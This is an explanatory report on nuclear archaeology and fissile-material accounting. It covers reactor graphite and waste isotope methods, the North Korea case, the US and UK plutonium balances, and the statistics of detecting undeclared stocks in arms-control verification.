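Titanium changes much more slowly because titanium-48 absorbs neutrons almost 500 times less readily than boron-10. Each absorption turns titanium-48 into titanium-49. By a fluence of 10²², the ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49 has fallen from about 13.6 to about 6.3, a change that a laboratory can easily measure. Uranium and plutonium impurities are useful over a wide range of fluences, and combining measurements of several elements reduces the error.

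### How accurate the graphite method is

Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent from a slightly different technique, which measured long-lived radioactive isotopes such as calcium-41. *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (Gasner and Glaser, 2011) gives an uncertainty of 3 to 7 per cent for the graphite method. Inspectors need enough well-placed samples and reliable information about the reactor's design to achieve this. They don't need a detailed operating history, although it reduces the error or the number of samples needed.

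The most important trial took place at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. A US team estimated how much plutonium one of the station's two reactors had produced over its lifetime, using only titanium ratios from 90 places in the core. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, the team did not know the operator's figure. Gesh reports that the two figures agreed within the stated uncertainty. The operator had based its figure on records of reprocessed fuel, which made it an independent check on the estimate.

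It was only one reactor, and its owner cooperated fully. Britain and the United States practised sampling at another closed graphite reactor in 2022, and the United States held a verification exercise with Canada in 2021. A hostile government might give inspectors fewer samples or an inaccurate description of the fuel. But it could not easily falsify the ratios throughout the core, because only neutrons can change them in the way the method measures.

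The result includes plutonium still in spent fuel, which inspectors must subtract to find how much the state could have separated. They also cannot tell from a single ratio when the reactor made the plutonium. Rademacher's *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology* (2026) combines several ratios to recover more of the operating history. The examples so far are simulations of Trawsfynydd and of a heavy-water power reactor.

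### What changes in a heavy-water reactor

Israel, India and Pakistan relied more on reactors moderated by heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. An operator can drain or replace the water, so inspectors need to sample a solid part of the core. Gasner and Glaser propose sampling the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. Fuel tubes run through it, so inspectors could take samples close to the fuel in many parts of the core. The calandria in these reactors is typically made of an aluminium alloy containing small amounts of other elements.

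They tested the idea by simulating NRX, a Canadian research reactor. India's CIRUS reactor, which made the plutonium for the country's 1974 nuclear test, was a copy of NRX, and Pakistan's first Khushab reactor is reportedly similar.

The neutron flux in a heavy-water reactor is about ten times higher than in a graphite reactor, so boron-10 disappears quickly. Gasner and Glaser found that chlorine, calcium, titanium and nickel would be more useful. They also proposed that inspectors average the samples along one fuel channel and use a reactor model to estimate total production from that channel, rather than first mapping the whole core. In one example, an average fluence of 4 × 10²² in one ring of channels implied that the reactor had made 264 kg over its lifetime. Each additional channel would give another estimate, so inspectors could check whether the estimates agreed.

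These results come from calculations, and Gasner and Glaser called for a full-scale trial. The errors would be larger if inspectors had to sample an outer vessel because they could not reach material near the fuel.

Heavy-water reactors can also make tritium, the gas that boosts some warheads, by exposing lithium to neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. The fluence could be the same in both cases, and Fetter considered it virtually impossible to tell the two apart with his method. A state could therefore claim that a high fluence came from making tritium. *Nuclear Archaeology to Distinguish Plutonium and Tritium Production Modes in Heavy-Water Reactors*, by de Troullioud de Lanversin, Göttsche and Glaser, addresses this problem. Until someone demonstrates a solution on a real reactor, inspectors would also need to check the state's tritium records.

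### Working backwards from reprocessing waste

If inspectors cannot sample the reactor, they may be able to sample the highly radioactive waste from the reprocessing plant. The isotopes in this waste depend largely on its age and on the fuel's burnup, which is the energy the reactor extracted from each kilogram of fuel, measured in megawatt-days (MWd). Burnup is especially informative because low-burnup fuel contains plutonium with a higher share of plutonium-239, which makes it better for weapons.

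Physicists can calculate what waste a known operating history would produce. Inspectors have the opposite task, which mathematicians call an inverse problem: they have the waste and want to find the history. They can solve it by trial and error:

1. Choose a possible history, such as two production campaigns with particular burnups and dates.
2. Simulate the reactor and the later radioactive decay to predict the isotopes in the waste.
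3. Compare the prediction with the measurements.
4. Give the history a high probability if they match closely and a low one if they do not.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, concentrating on the histories that fit best.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

*probability of a history, given the waste ∝ probability of the waste, given that history × initial probability of the history*

The result is a range of plausible histories. If several very different ones fit the waste, they all remain in the range.

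*Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* tests the method on a hypothetical state that declares one campaign, hides another, and has mixed the waste from both in one tank.

| | Declared campaign | Hidden campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Burnup | 1.8 MWd/kg | 0.8 MWd/kg |
| Age of the waste | 10 years | 30 years |
| Plutonium-239 content of the plutonium | 92% | 96% |
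| Share of the mixed waste | 40% | 60% |

The test used five isotopes: caesium-137, strontium-90, europium-154, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142. The first three decay at different rates, and the last two are stable. After 10 years, about 79 per cent of the caesium-137 and 45 per cent of the europium-154 remain. After 30 years, the figures are 50 and 9 per cent. A mixture of old and new waste may therefore contain isotopes in proportions that a single campaign could not have produced.

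With an assumed error of 5 per cent for each isotope, the calculation correctly recovered both burnups, both ages and the shares of the mixture without using the state's declaration. When the analysts added what the state had declared about one campaign, the uncertainty about the hidden campaign fell by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Inspectors should probably run the calculation both with and without the declaration, because a false declaration could bias the result that uses it.

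The test was easier than a real inspection because the measurements were simulated and the calculation assumed that there had been two campaigns. Real inspectors would have to work out how many there had been.

A larger set of simulations gave mixed results. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) first tested the method on 600 samples, each from a single batch of fuel. It identified the reactor type almost every time, and for 573 samples it also recovered the burnup, age, initial enrichment and power density. They then tested it on 190 mixtures of two batches from a civilian power reactor. The method usually worked if at least one batch had a high burnup but mostly failed when both had a low burnup.

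This is a serious weakness, since a weapons programme would use low-burnup fuel. The method did succeed on the two low-burnup campaigns of Göttsche's imaginary state, probably because the two tests made different assumptions. Jung and colleagues allowed errors of 10 per cent and considered burnups from 0.5 to 50 MWd/kg, whereas Göttsche's test allowed errors of 5 per cent and considered burnups only up to 3 MWd/kg. Inspectors who already knew that the fuel came from a plutonium production reactor could narrow the search in the same way. Even where the method failed, it correctly showed that the burnup had been low.

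Work with real waste is much less advanced. Figueroa and Göttsche presented what they called first experimental results in 2021, but Jung and colleagues still describe the earlier research as preliminary and based on simulations. They expect real measurements to be harder because some isotopes are difficult to distinguish in a mass spectrometer and a real tank may contain waste from many batches.

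Unruh and Göttsche (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology with normalizing flows*, use a type of neural network that estimates a range of probable histories directly from the isotopes. If the waste came from several campaigns, the network can show a separate peak for each one. They also check how often the network's ranges contain the true answer. A 90 per cent range, for example, should contain it in about 90 per cent of test cases. This check is essential for arms control because ranges that are too narrow could lead inspectors to accuse an honest state.

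### North Korea in 1992

Inspectors used a much simpler version of waste analysis in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its graphite reactor at Yongbyon. It showed inspectors 84 grams of plutonium and said the rest of the original fuel was still in the reactor.

The declared plutonium contained 2.4 per cent plutonium-240. Reprocessing leaves a little plutonium in the waste, and that plutonium should have had the same composition if it came from the same fuel. Inspectors found that it contained only about 2.25 per cent plutonium-240, so some of it must have come from other fuel.

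That difference could not tell them how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. A simple calculation shows why. If every batch left the same share of its plutonium in the waste, and the waste was well mixed, then:

*hidden plutonium ÷ declared plutonium = (2.4 − 2.25) ÷ (2.25 − x)*

Here *x* is the percentage of plutonium-240 in the hidden plutonium, which the inspectors did not know.

| Plutonium-240 in the hidden plutonium | Hidden plutonium implied by 84 grams declared |
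|---|---|
| 2.24% | 1,260 grams |
| 2.20% | 252 grams |
| 1.50% | 17 grams |

According to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013), inspectors also had environmental samples that indicated at least three reprocessing campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The reactor had also shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload between half and all of its fuel. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms of undeclared plutonium, but could not establish whether it came from the Yongbyon reactor, a Soviet-supplied research reactor nearby, or both. One outside estimate put the amount at up to 14 kg.

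The IAEA wanted to sample more of the waste, and in February 1993 it called for special inspections. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but US negotiators persuaded it to suspend the decision in June.

The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to settle the question. If North Korea had told the truth, most of the rods had been there since 1986 and would have a higher burnup than rods loaded in 1989. Inspectors would have needed to know where each rod had been, because fuel burns faster in the middle of the core. In 1994 the operators unloaded the reactor very quickly and apparently mixed up the rods on purpose, while the inspectors could only watch. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency's ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

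Christensen and colleagues calculate that antineutrino detectors could have provided the missing evidence. Reactors emit antineutrinos in enormous numbers, and no practical shielding can block them. Their energies depend partly on how much of the reactor's power comes from plutonium, which builds up as the fuel ages. A detector outside the building could therefore have shown whether the fuel was older or newer than declared, without anyone tracking the rods.

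The graphite could still provide a check on the reactor's total production. *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang, 2011) explains how inspectors could apply the method at Yongbyon. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the reactor had made 77 kg of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9 kg. Most of this uncertainty comes from guesses about how hard North Korea ran the reactor. A graphite measurement with an error of 3 to 7 per cent would reduce the uncertainty to about 2 to 5 kg.

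However, such a measurement might not show what happened in 1989. The graphite has been exposed to neutrons from every campaign since 1986, and removing fuel early does not change the exposure it has already received. Inspectors would have to subtract the plutonium produced in later campaigns, and each of those amounts is uncertain by about 2 kg. They would do better to combine the graphite results with new samples of the waste.

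### Uranium-234 in enrichment waste

Enrichment plants do not change one isotope into another, so their equipment contains no equivalent of the boron in reactor graphite. The amount of waste alone also does not show what a plant made. Fetter calculates that 1,000 kg of depleted uranium containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of weapons-grade HEU or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

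He proposed measuring uranium-234, an isotope that makes up about 54 parts per million of natural uranium. It is lighter than uranium-235, so an enrichment plant removes it from the waste more effectively. A plant making HEU passes the uranium through more enrichment stages than one making reactor fuel, so its waste contains less uranium-234 for the same amount of uranium-235.

| Product | Uranium-234 in waste with 0.2% uranium-235 | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 |
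|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel (3%) | 7.19 parts per million | 278 |
| HEU (90%) | 6.41 parts per million | 312 |

The ratio is about 12 per cent higher for HEU, which a good laboratory could easily detect. But the amount of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 per cent between places, so this variation could mask the difference or produce a similar one. Inspectors would need to measure the original ore or some of the enriched product as well.

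Blending the waste defeats the method. If an operator mixes equal amounts of the two kinds of waste in the table, the mixture contains about 6.8 parts per million of uranium-234. Inspectors would expect the same concentration from a plant that had only ever made uranium enriched to between 4 and 10 per cent, so they could not tell from the mixture that half of it came from HEU production. The same problem arises without deception if a plant draws off reactor fuel and HEU at the same time, as large US plants did.

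A state could also hide the waste from making HEU. Fetter thought this would be difficult in a large programme, since concealing 10 per cent of US production would mean hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. It would be easy in a small programme, because making one significant quantity of HEU, which the IAEA counts as 25 kg of uranium-235, leaves about 4.9 tonnes of waste, which fills about half of one large storage cylinder.

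Fetter suggested dating the waste to make concealment harder. Uranium-235 slowly decays into protactinium-231. Enrichment removes the protactinium, which then builds up again, so the amount present shows when the uranium went through the plant. If the state had removed the waste from its HEU campaigns, inspectors might notice that some years were missing, but blending the waste would confuse the dates.

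### Radiation damage in plastic seals

A newer proposal is to look for traces in the enrichment plant itself. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, studied PTFE (Teflon), a plastic that plants commonly use for the seals between pipes. Uranium gas inside the pipes emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and permanently break its long molecules.

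Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234, even though it makes up only about 1 per cent of weapons-grade uranium. Its share rises with enrichment, so HEU damages the plastic faster than reactor fuel does. The damage leaves shorter molecules, which crystallise more completely when melted plastic cools and so release more heat. A laboratory can measure this heat to work out the radiation dose.

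Connick and colleagues irradiated PTFE film with a beam of helium ions, the particles that make up alpha radiation. They fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate the heat that PTFE would release after exposure to uranium at different enrichments.

| Exposure | Heat released on crystallising |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 joules per gram |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 20.5 joules per gram |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 22.9 joules per gram |
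| Uranium enriched to 90% | 27.3 joules per gram |

The differences were much larger than chance would explain. They concluded that the method could detect production of less HEU than a single weapon contains.

Inspectors cannot tell from one seal whether a plant made a little HEU or a lot of reactor fuel, because both could give the same dose. The plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 per cent uranium as 90 per cent uranium to cause the same damage, and inspectors could ask where that fuel had gone. They could also take a second seal from a point in the plant where the enrichment was different.

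A state might try to imitate the damage with an accelerator. Connick and colleagues therefore cut irradiated film into slices about one micrometre thick and measured how the damage changed with depth. The damage stopped at about 20 micrometres, as expected. Uranium gas emits particles in every direction, so it should leave a different pattern from a beam that hits the surface straight on. The undamaged plastic underneath also shows what the seal was like when it was new.

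The method looks promising, but the experiment used new film and an artificial beam. Seals from a working plant may have spent decades exposed to corrosive gas, heat and pressure. An operator who wanted to hide HEU production would probably replace the seals rather than forge the damage. Inspectors might notice that a replacement seal had received too little radiation for its declared age, but they could not recover the history of the discarded original.

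Success would be especially valuable because past HEU production is so uncertain. Connick and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the global uncertainty at plus or minus 120 tonnes. Much of the HEU came from older gaseous diffusion plants, where the gas was at higher pressure and the doses would have been greater. The team thinks PTFE could work there too but has not tested samples from such a plant.

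### When the evidence is out of reach

All of these methods depend on someone having kept the right material. Inspectors cannot sample a reactor core after the operator has dismantled it and disposed of the parts. If the operator has entombed the reactor by filling it with concrete, the graphite may be intact, but inspectors would have to drill through the concrete to reach it and might not be able to tell exactly where each sample came from. Governments that plan to dismantle a production reactor could avoid these problems by first cutting a set of samples and storing them under seal, preferably with foreign observers present.

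Waste can remain available for longer than the reactor that produced it, but sampling it is often difficult. Some old US tanks contain sludge and solids in hard-to-reach places, so a sample may represent only part of the contents. Many countries vitrify such waste, melting it into glass for permanent disposal. Vitrification does not change the isotope ratios within an element, but inspectors would need heavily shielded equipment to cut samples from the glass blocks, and each block might contain waste from many campaigns. Sampling the liquid before vitrification would be much easier. Once the state has buried the glass deep underground, inspectors may have no practical way to reach it.

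Access is also a political problem. Göttsche notes that states have no legal obligation to give the IAEA details of their past nuclear activities. Inspectors have even fewer rights in the nuclear-armed states. Göttsche suggests starting with joint exercises at civilian reactors, or with an inspection of only one or two years of a military plant's records. He expects the methods to need at least another decade of research before they are fully developed and tested.

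Inspectors can sample a reactor or an enrichment plant only if they know it exists. This matters most for HEU, because a centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than a production reactor. Measurements at every declared enrichment plant could confirm a state's figures exactly and still miss HEU made somewhere else.

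## Closing the material balance and counting the weapons it could hide

An estimate of past production doesn't show how much plutonium or HEU a state should have today, because states also use, lose and trade the material. Inspectors therefore need a material balance. They start with everything the state produced or imported, subtract everything that has left its stock, and compare the result with the stock that someone has measured:

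*expected stock = production + imports − tests − waste − decay − reactor use − transfers out*

*inventory difference = expected stock − measured stock*

### The US plutonium account

The United States published its first plutonium balance in 1996, covering the years up to 1994. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (US Department of Energy, 2012) updated it. The figures are in tonnes.

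| | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in production reactors | 103.4 | 103.4 |
| Received from research reactors, industry and other countries | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Used in tests and in war | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | −3.4 | −7.8 |
| Burned or transformed in reactors | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Lost to radioactive decay | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Transferred to industry and other countries | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
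| **Expected stock** | **102.3** | **97.8** |
| **Measured stock** | **99.5** | **95.4** |
| **Inventory difference** | **2.8** | **2.4** |

At 8 kg each, the inventory difference was 350 significant quantities in 1994 and 300 in 2009.

Production is by far the largest entry in the material balance, so a small percentage error in it has a large effect on the result. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 declaration, reports that 68 per cent of the inventory difference arose before the late 1960s, when engineers had less accurate ways to predict reactor output and measure plutonium.

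Transfers are easier to check because the other party keeps accounts too. Britain recorded sending 5.37 tonnes of plutonium to the United States between 1960 and 1979 in exchange for HEU and tritium, and the US figure is 5.366 tonnes. Most other lines in the material balance have no such independent record.

Foreign inspectors could not close this balance from the published figures. The United States still classifies the plutonium it sent abroad under military agreements, along with any losses by the Defense Department. In 2009, 67.7 tonnes of the measured stock were in the weapons stockpile or at Pantex, the plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Inspectors without access to either could have measured less than a third of that stock.

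### How waste can change the answer

The amount in waste is especially uncertain. The official figure rose from 3.4 to 7.8 tonnes between 1994 and 2009, but mainly because the Department of Energy discarded old residues instead of recovering their plutonium. This moved plutonium from the stock to waste without changing the inventory difference. The difference fell by 0.4 tonnes because workers recovered plutonium while cleaning out Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, and the Hanford production site in Washington State.

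The Department also found that Rocky Flats had underestimated its early waste. The plant's accounts showed 332.5 kg discarded between 1954 and 1970, but the revised estimate is 1,101 kg. The Department had not yet entered this correction in the 2009 balance, where it would reduce the inventory difference from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6.

The Department keeps a separate estimate of plutonium in waste for safety and environmental purposes, which came to 9.7 tonnes in 2009. In *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, Alvarez (2011) argued that the government should revise its accounts. A version published by the Institute for Policy Studies gives his preliminary estimate as 12.7 tonnes, including 7.9 tonnes in solid waste and 2.7 tonnes in high-level waste. About 3.7 tonnes of the total was material the government already knew about but had not previously classed as waste.

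The choice of waste figure makes a large difference to the 2009 balance:

| Plutonium in waste | Expected stock | Measured stock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 tonnes (official balance) | 97.8 tonnes | 95.4 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes missing |
| 9.7 tonnes (official waste estimate) | 95.9 tonnes | 95.4 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes missing |
| 12.7 tonnes (Alvarez) | 92.9 tonnes | 95.4 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes too many |

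This comparison is rough because the waste estimates may include plutonium left out of the production accounts. But it shows how a state could hide plutonium by exaggerating its waste, even if inspectors had verified its production exactly. A state that claimed 12.7 tonnes of plutonium in its waste when it had only 7.8 could hide 4.9 tonnes, or about 600 significant quantities. Inspectors would have to measure the waste itself to disprove the claim.

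### US uranium and the British surplus

*Highly Enriched Uranium*, the US government's account of its HEU from 1945 to 1996, gives both the calculated and actual stocks as 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235. The two figures match because the report subtracts an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes as if it were another removal. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because the published version omits transfers to other countries, classified transactions and total removals.

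The 3.2 tonnes, about 128 significant quantities, is also a net figure. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had an apparent loss of 1,017 kg, while the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had an apparent gain of 422 kg. Across all the Department of Energy sites, *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists apparent losses of 2,048 kg and gains of 437 kg. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the total makes the accounts look more accurate than they are. The figure also excludes differences inside the gaseous diffusion plants that made most of the HEU, because the operators could not separate the HEU in the equipment from uranium at lower enrichments.

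Britain has more plutonium than its records account for. According to the UK government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), Aldermaston, which makes the plutonium and uranium parts of British warheads, had recorded acquisitions of 16.83 tonnes and removals of 13.61 tonnes. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the measured stock was 3.51 tonnes. The surplus of 0.29 tonnes equals 1.7 per cent of acquisitions.

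The government attributed the surplus mainly to poor early records. The original documents for early transfers from Sellafield, the main source of the plutonium, had been destroyed, although the site's annual accounts survived. Records from other sites were missing or incomplete, and they did not identify the sources of 0.37 tonnes. The review did not trace the plutonium back to the reactors, so it tested only part of the production history.

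A surplus may look harmless, but it should worry inspectors almost as much as a shortage. If Britain had hidden 290 kg before declaring its stock, its books would have balanced exactly, and it would have had 36 undeclared significant quantities. (The British report counts a surplus as a positive inventory difference, while the US report on HEU counts a loss as positive, so anyone comparing them has to check the signs.)

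The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* concluded that no state with such a programme could ever account for all its material with absolute accuracy.

### Why a gap is not proof of hidden material

Plutonium and uranium stick to pipes, ducts and glove boxes, where they are hard to measure. Workers spill some and underestimate how much is in the waste, and clerks make mistakes in the records. Instruments that consistently read slightly high or low create errors that build up over decades. All of these can produce an inventory difference even if no one has hidden or stolen anything.

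*Plutonium Removals* points out that the sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement errors. This pattern is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of measurement error, because a thief or a government diverting material would also have had the most opportunity there. The Department of Energy said that it and its contractors had investigated every difference because they could not dismiss the possibility of theft.

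Misunderstanding old records can also make material appear to be missing. In the 1990s, a report on waste at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, gave the impression that 170 kg of uranium-235 had disappeared between 1965 and 1968. Modern Power Systems' *No evidence of loss found* reports that a government review traced the figure to a misreading of 30-year-old accounting terms. Under modern practices, the unexplained amount would have been significantly less than 86 kg, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

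Recent accounts are much more precise. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* lists an apparent gain of only 1.1 kg of plutonium at Sellafield for the year. But most of the uncertainty about the older arsenals comes from what operators failed to measure in the 1950s, and better accounting now cannot correct that.

### The chance that an omission escapes detection

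The National Research Council worked out how much a state could hide within this uncertainty. In its example, the state has 100 tonnes of material. The accounting uncertainty is 2 tonnes, or two standard errors, so there is a 95 per cent chance that the true stock is within 2 tonnes of the inspectors' estimate. The inspectors raise an alarm if the declared stock is more than 2 tonnes below their estimate.

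If the state leaves *u* tonnes out of its declaration, its chance of escaping detection is:

*Φ(1.96 − u/σ)*

Here *σ* is the standard error, 1 tonne, and *Φ(x)* is the chance that a normally distributed estimate is less than *x* standard errors above its average. The 1.96 is the more exact number of standard errors that a 95 per cent range extends on each side of the estimate.

Suppose the state omits 2 tonnes and declares 98. The inspectors raise an alarm if their estimate exceeds 99.96 tonnes, which is 1.96 tonnes above the declaration. Their estimates average 100 tonnes, so they raise the alarm slightly more than half the time and miss the omission 48 per cent of the time.

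| Omitted from the declaration | Share of the 2-tonne margin | Chance of escaping | Significant quantities, if plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 97.5% | 0 |
| 0.4 tonnes | One fifth | 94% | 50 |
| 1 tonne | Half | 83% | 125 |
| 2 tonnes | All | 48% | 250 |
| 3 tonnes | One and a half times | 15% | 375 |
| 4 tonnes | Twice | 2% | 500 |

A state cannot safely hide as much material as the whole margin of error, because it would have roughly an even chance of being caught. A cautious cheat would hide only about a fifth of the margin, because the chance of an alarm would then be just 6 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for an honest state.

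The figure of one fifth is a judgement about how much risk a government would take. A bolder government might hide half the margin and accept a 17 per cent chance of an alarm, so inspectors shouldn't assume that a state that passes the test has hidden at most a fifth. By the same formula, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching an omission only if it is at least 3.6 tonnes. Neither side can be confident whether an omission between 0.4 and 3.6 tonnes would raise an alarm.

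The formula assumes that the inspectors' estimate is right on average. The National Research Council considers some bias inevitable and difficult to measure. If the estimate is on average 1 tonne too low, the chance that a 2-tonne omission goes undetected rises from 48 to 83 per cent. If it is on average 1 tonne too high, that chance falls to 15 per cent, but an honest state would set off a false alarm 17 per cent of the time. A state that knows its true stock may also know whether the inspectors' estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

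A state hiding material must decide how much to omit from its declaration before it knows how accurate the inspection will be. If the standard error turned out to be half a tonne, an omission of 1 tonne would escape detection only 48 per cent of the time. Informants, forged records and other evidence that the formula leaves out could also expose the omission.

What inspectors should conclude from an alarm depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. Suppose they think the state has hidden either 2 tonnes or nothing.

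| Initial suspicion | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 84% | 11% |

If inspectors initially put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent, an honest error is still the more likely explanation for an alarm, but if they start at 20 per cent, the alarm is strong evidence of cheating. If they suspected an omission of only 0.4 tonnes, however, a clean result would lower a 20 per cent suspicion to just 19 per cent or so.

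### Converting the margin into weapons

The National Research Council judged in 2005 that accounting uncertainties were unlikely to be below 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for HEU. It applied these percentages to each state's estimated stocks and converted the results into significant quantities.

The same calculation is possible with later estimates from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, in *Global stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, 2010* (2013). For Russia, which had 128 tonnes of military plutonium and 670 tonnes of HEU, it goes as follows:

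- 128,000 kg × 2% ÷ 8 kg = 320 significant quantities of plutonium
- 670,000 kg × 4% ÷ 25 kg ≈ 1,070 significant quantities of HEU
- 320 + 1,070 = 1,390 in total, and a fifth of that is about 280

| State | Margin in the 2005 study | Weapons it could confidently hide (2005 judgement) | Margin with 2010 stocks | One fifth of the 2010 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | Several hundred | 1,390 | 280 |
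| United States | 1,400 | Several hundred | 1,050 | 210 |
| France | 60 | One or two dozen | 65 | 13 |
| Britain | 50 | One or two dozen | 53 | 11 |
| China | 40 | One or two dozen | 30 | 6 |
| Pakistan | 2 | At most one or two | 4 | 1 |
| India | 1 | At most one or two | 3 | Less than 1 |
| Israel | 1 | At most one or two | 2 | Less than 1 |

The margins are measured in significant quantities, and an experienced state can make more than one weapon from each. The 2005 judgements therefore allow for more weapons than a fifth of the margin might suggest. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, a moderately sophisticated weapon could contain as little as 3 to 4 kg of plutonium or 12 to 15 kg of HEU. At those amounts, a fifth of Russia's 2010 margin would be enough for roughly 500 weapons.

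The recalculated figures are still estimates for 2010, and they leave out 104 tonnes of HEU that Russia and the United States each planned to blend down for reactor fuel. The world's HEU stock was about 1,200 tonnes in 2019, close to the 1,270 tonnes in the 2010 estimate, so the large stocks have probably not changed enough to alter the conclusion. China's figure is more doubtful because its arsenal has grown.

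Most of the uncertainty comes from past production and waste, and it remains when a state blends down HEU or disposes of plutonium. The lower totals for Russia and the United States therefore do not reflect better accounting. Calculating the margin as a fixed percentage of the current stock will make it look smaller as the stock shrinks, but measuring old reactors and waste would reduce the actual uncertainty.

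Adding the two materials together also makes concealment look slightly easier than it is. A state that hid a fifth of its margin for each material would have to pass two tests. If the errors were independent, it would have about an 88 per cent chance of passing both, compared with 94 per cent for a single test.

Small programmes can have larger percentage errors. For North Korea, Göttsche uses very rough estimates of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of HEU, with uncertainties of up to 10 and 20 per cent respectively. The combined uncertainty amounts to around seven warheads, nearly all of it from HEU. He concludes that inspectors usually won't be able to rule out one or a few undeclared warheads, so the parties have to decide how many would matter militarily.

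### The plutonium inside each warhead

Even a perfect estimate of a state's total stock would not settle how many warheads it has. Suppose a state declares 500 kg of plutonium, all of it in 100 warheads, and inspectors are certain that it has no more than 500 kg. If each warhead contains 5 kg, the declaration is complete. But if each contains 4 kg, the 100 declared warheads account for only 400 kg, and the other 100 kg is enough for 25 hidden ones. This example comes from the National Research Council. In general:

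*possible hidden warheads = total plutonium ÷ plutonium per warhead − declared warheads*

If each warhead contained 3 kg, the state could be hiding 66 of them. The possible number grows with the size of the arsenal. For a stockpile of 3,748 warheads, the US total in 2023, overstating the average by half a kilogram would leave about 1.9 tonnes unexplained, enough for about 470 warheads containing 4 kg each.

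The National Research Council wanted states to declare the amount of material in each type of warhead. Governments classify these amounts as design information, partly because they show how little material a working weapon needs. Britain would not break down by test the 0.20 tonnes of plutonium it used in tests, because doing so could reveal classified information. The amount of material in a warhead may vary by a factor of two or more between designs, so inspectors could not use a published average to determine how much is in a particular type.

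Inspectors could adapt existing techniques to check the declared amount in randomly chosen warheads without learning other design details, but the Council doubted that states would allow this. It suggested that states could exchange the figures in encrypted form and reveal them only if a dispute arose after deep cuts.

Dismantlement gradually reveals the same information. If the state in the example dismantles 50 warheads of one type and hands over 250 kg of plutonium, inspectors can be reasonably confident that the other 50 contain the remaining 250 kg. If it hands over only 200 kg, they will want to know why 300 kg remains for 50 similar warheads.

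A state with 25 hidden warheads could cover the shortfall with 50 kg of plutonium from its hidden stock, but that would use up half the stock. By the time it had dismantled all 100 declared warheads, it would have had to hand over the rest to keep its account consistent. It might delay this by claiming that the remaining warheads were a heavier type, so inspectors would need to know the type of each warhead and choose at random which ones the state dismantled first.

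Göttsche describes a similar approach called deferred verification. The state declares all its fissile material but keeps its warheads and other sensitive items in a closed part of the stock. Inspectors measure the material in this part only when it comes out. Only about 15 per cent of the world's HEU and 7 per cent of its separated plutonium were in weapons in 2019, so inspectors could in principle measure most of the material without approaching a warhead. They could not confirm how much was in the closed part until the state had emptied it.

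## Deciding how much uncertainty to accept

No government can be certain that a rival has hidden nothing. Even after a full audit, Russia or the United States might have enough unaccounted-for material for hundreds of weapons. Other governments therefore have to decide how large a hidden stock they could tolerate, and how likely inspectors must be to find a larger one.

### Any violation, or one that matters

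A strict standard would require inspectors to be almost certain of detecting any violation, however small, while a more permissive one would require them to detect a militarily significant violation early enough for other states to respond.

Fetter rejects the strict standard because no inspection system could meet it. He thinks inspectors would be very unlikely to prove that Russia or China had not kept a dozen bombs. But he concedes that nobody can say in advance whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be significant, or whether timely warning means a day or a year.

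In states without nuclear weapons, the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. The deadline for detection is one month for separated plutonium or HEU, three months for material in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon component.

Inspectors could not come close to this goal when checking a large arsenal's past production. In the National Research Council's example of a 100-tonne stock with a standard error of 1 tonne, a state would have to omit about 3.24 tonnes before inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of raising an alarm. That is about 405 significant quantities of plutonium. For the same chance of detecting the omission of one significant quantity, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.5 kg, or 0.0025 per cent of the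 stock.

How much a hidden stock matters depends on how many warheads everyone else has. Suppose two rivals agree on a limit and one of them hides 100 warheads. For simplicity, assume each hidden warhead could destroy one of the honest side's warheads in a surprise attack.

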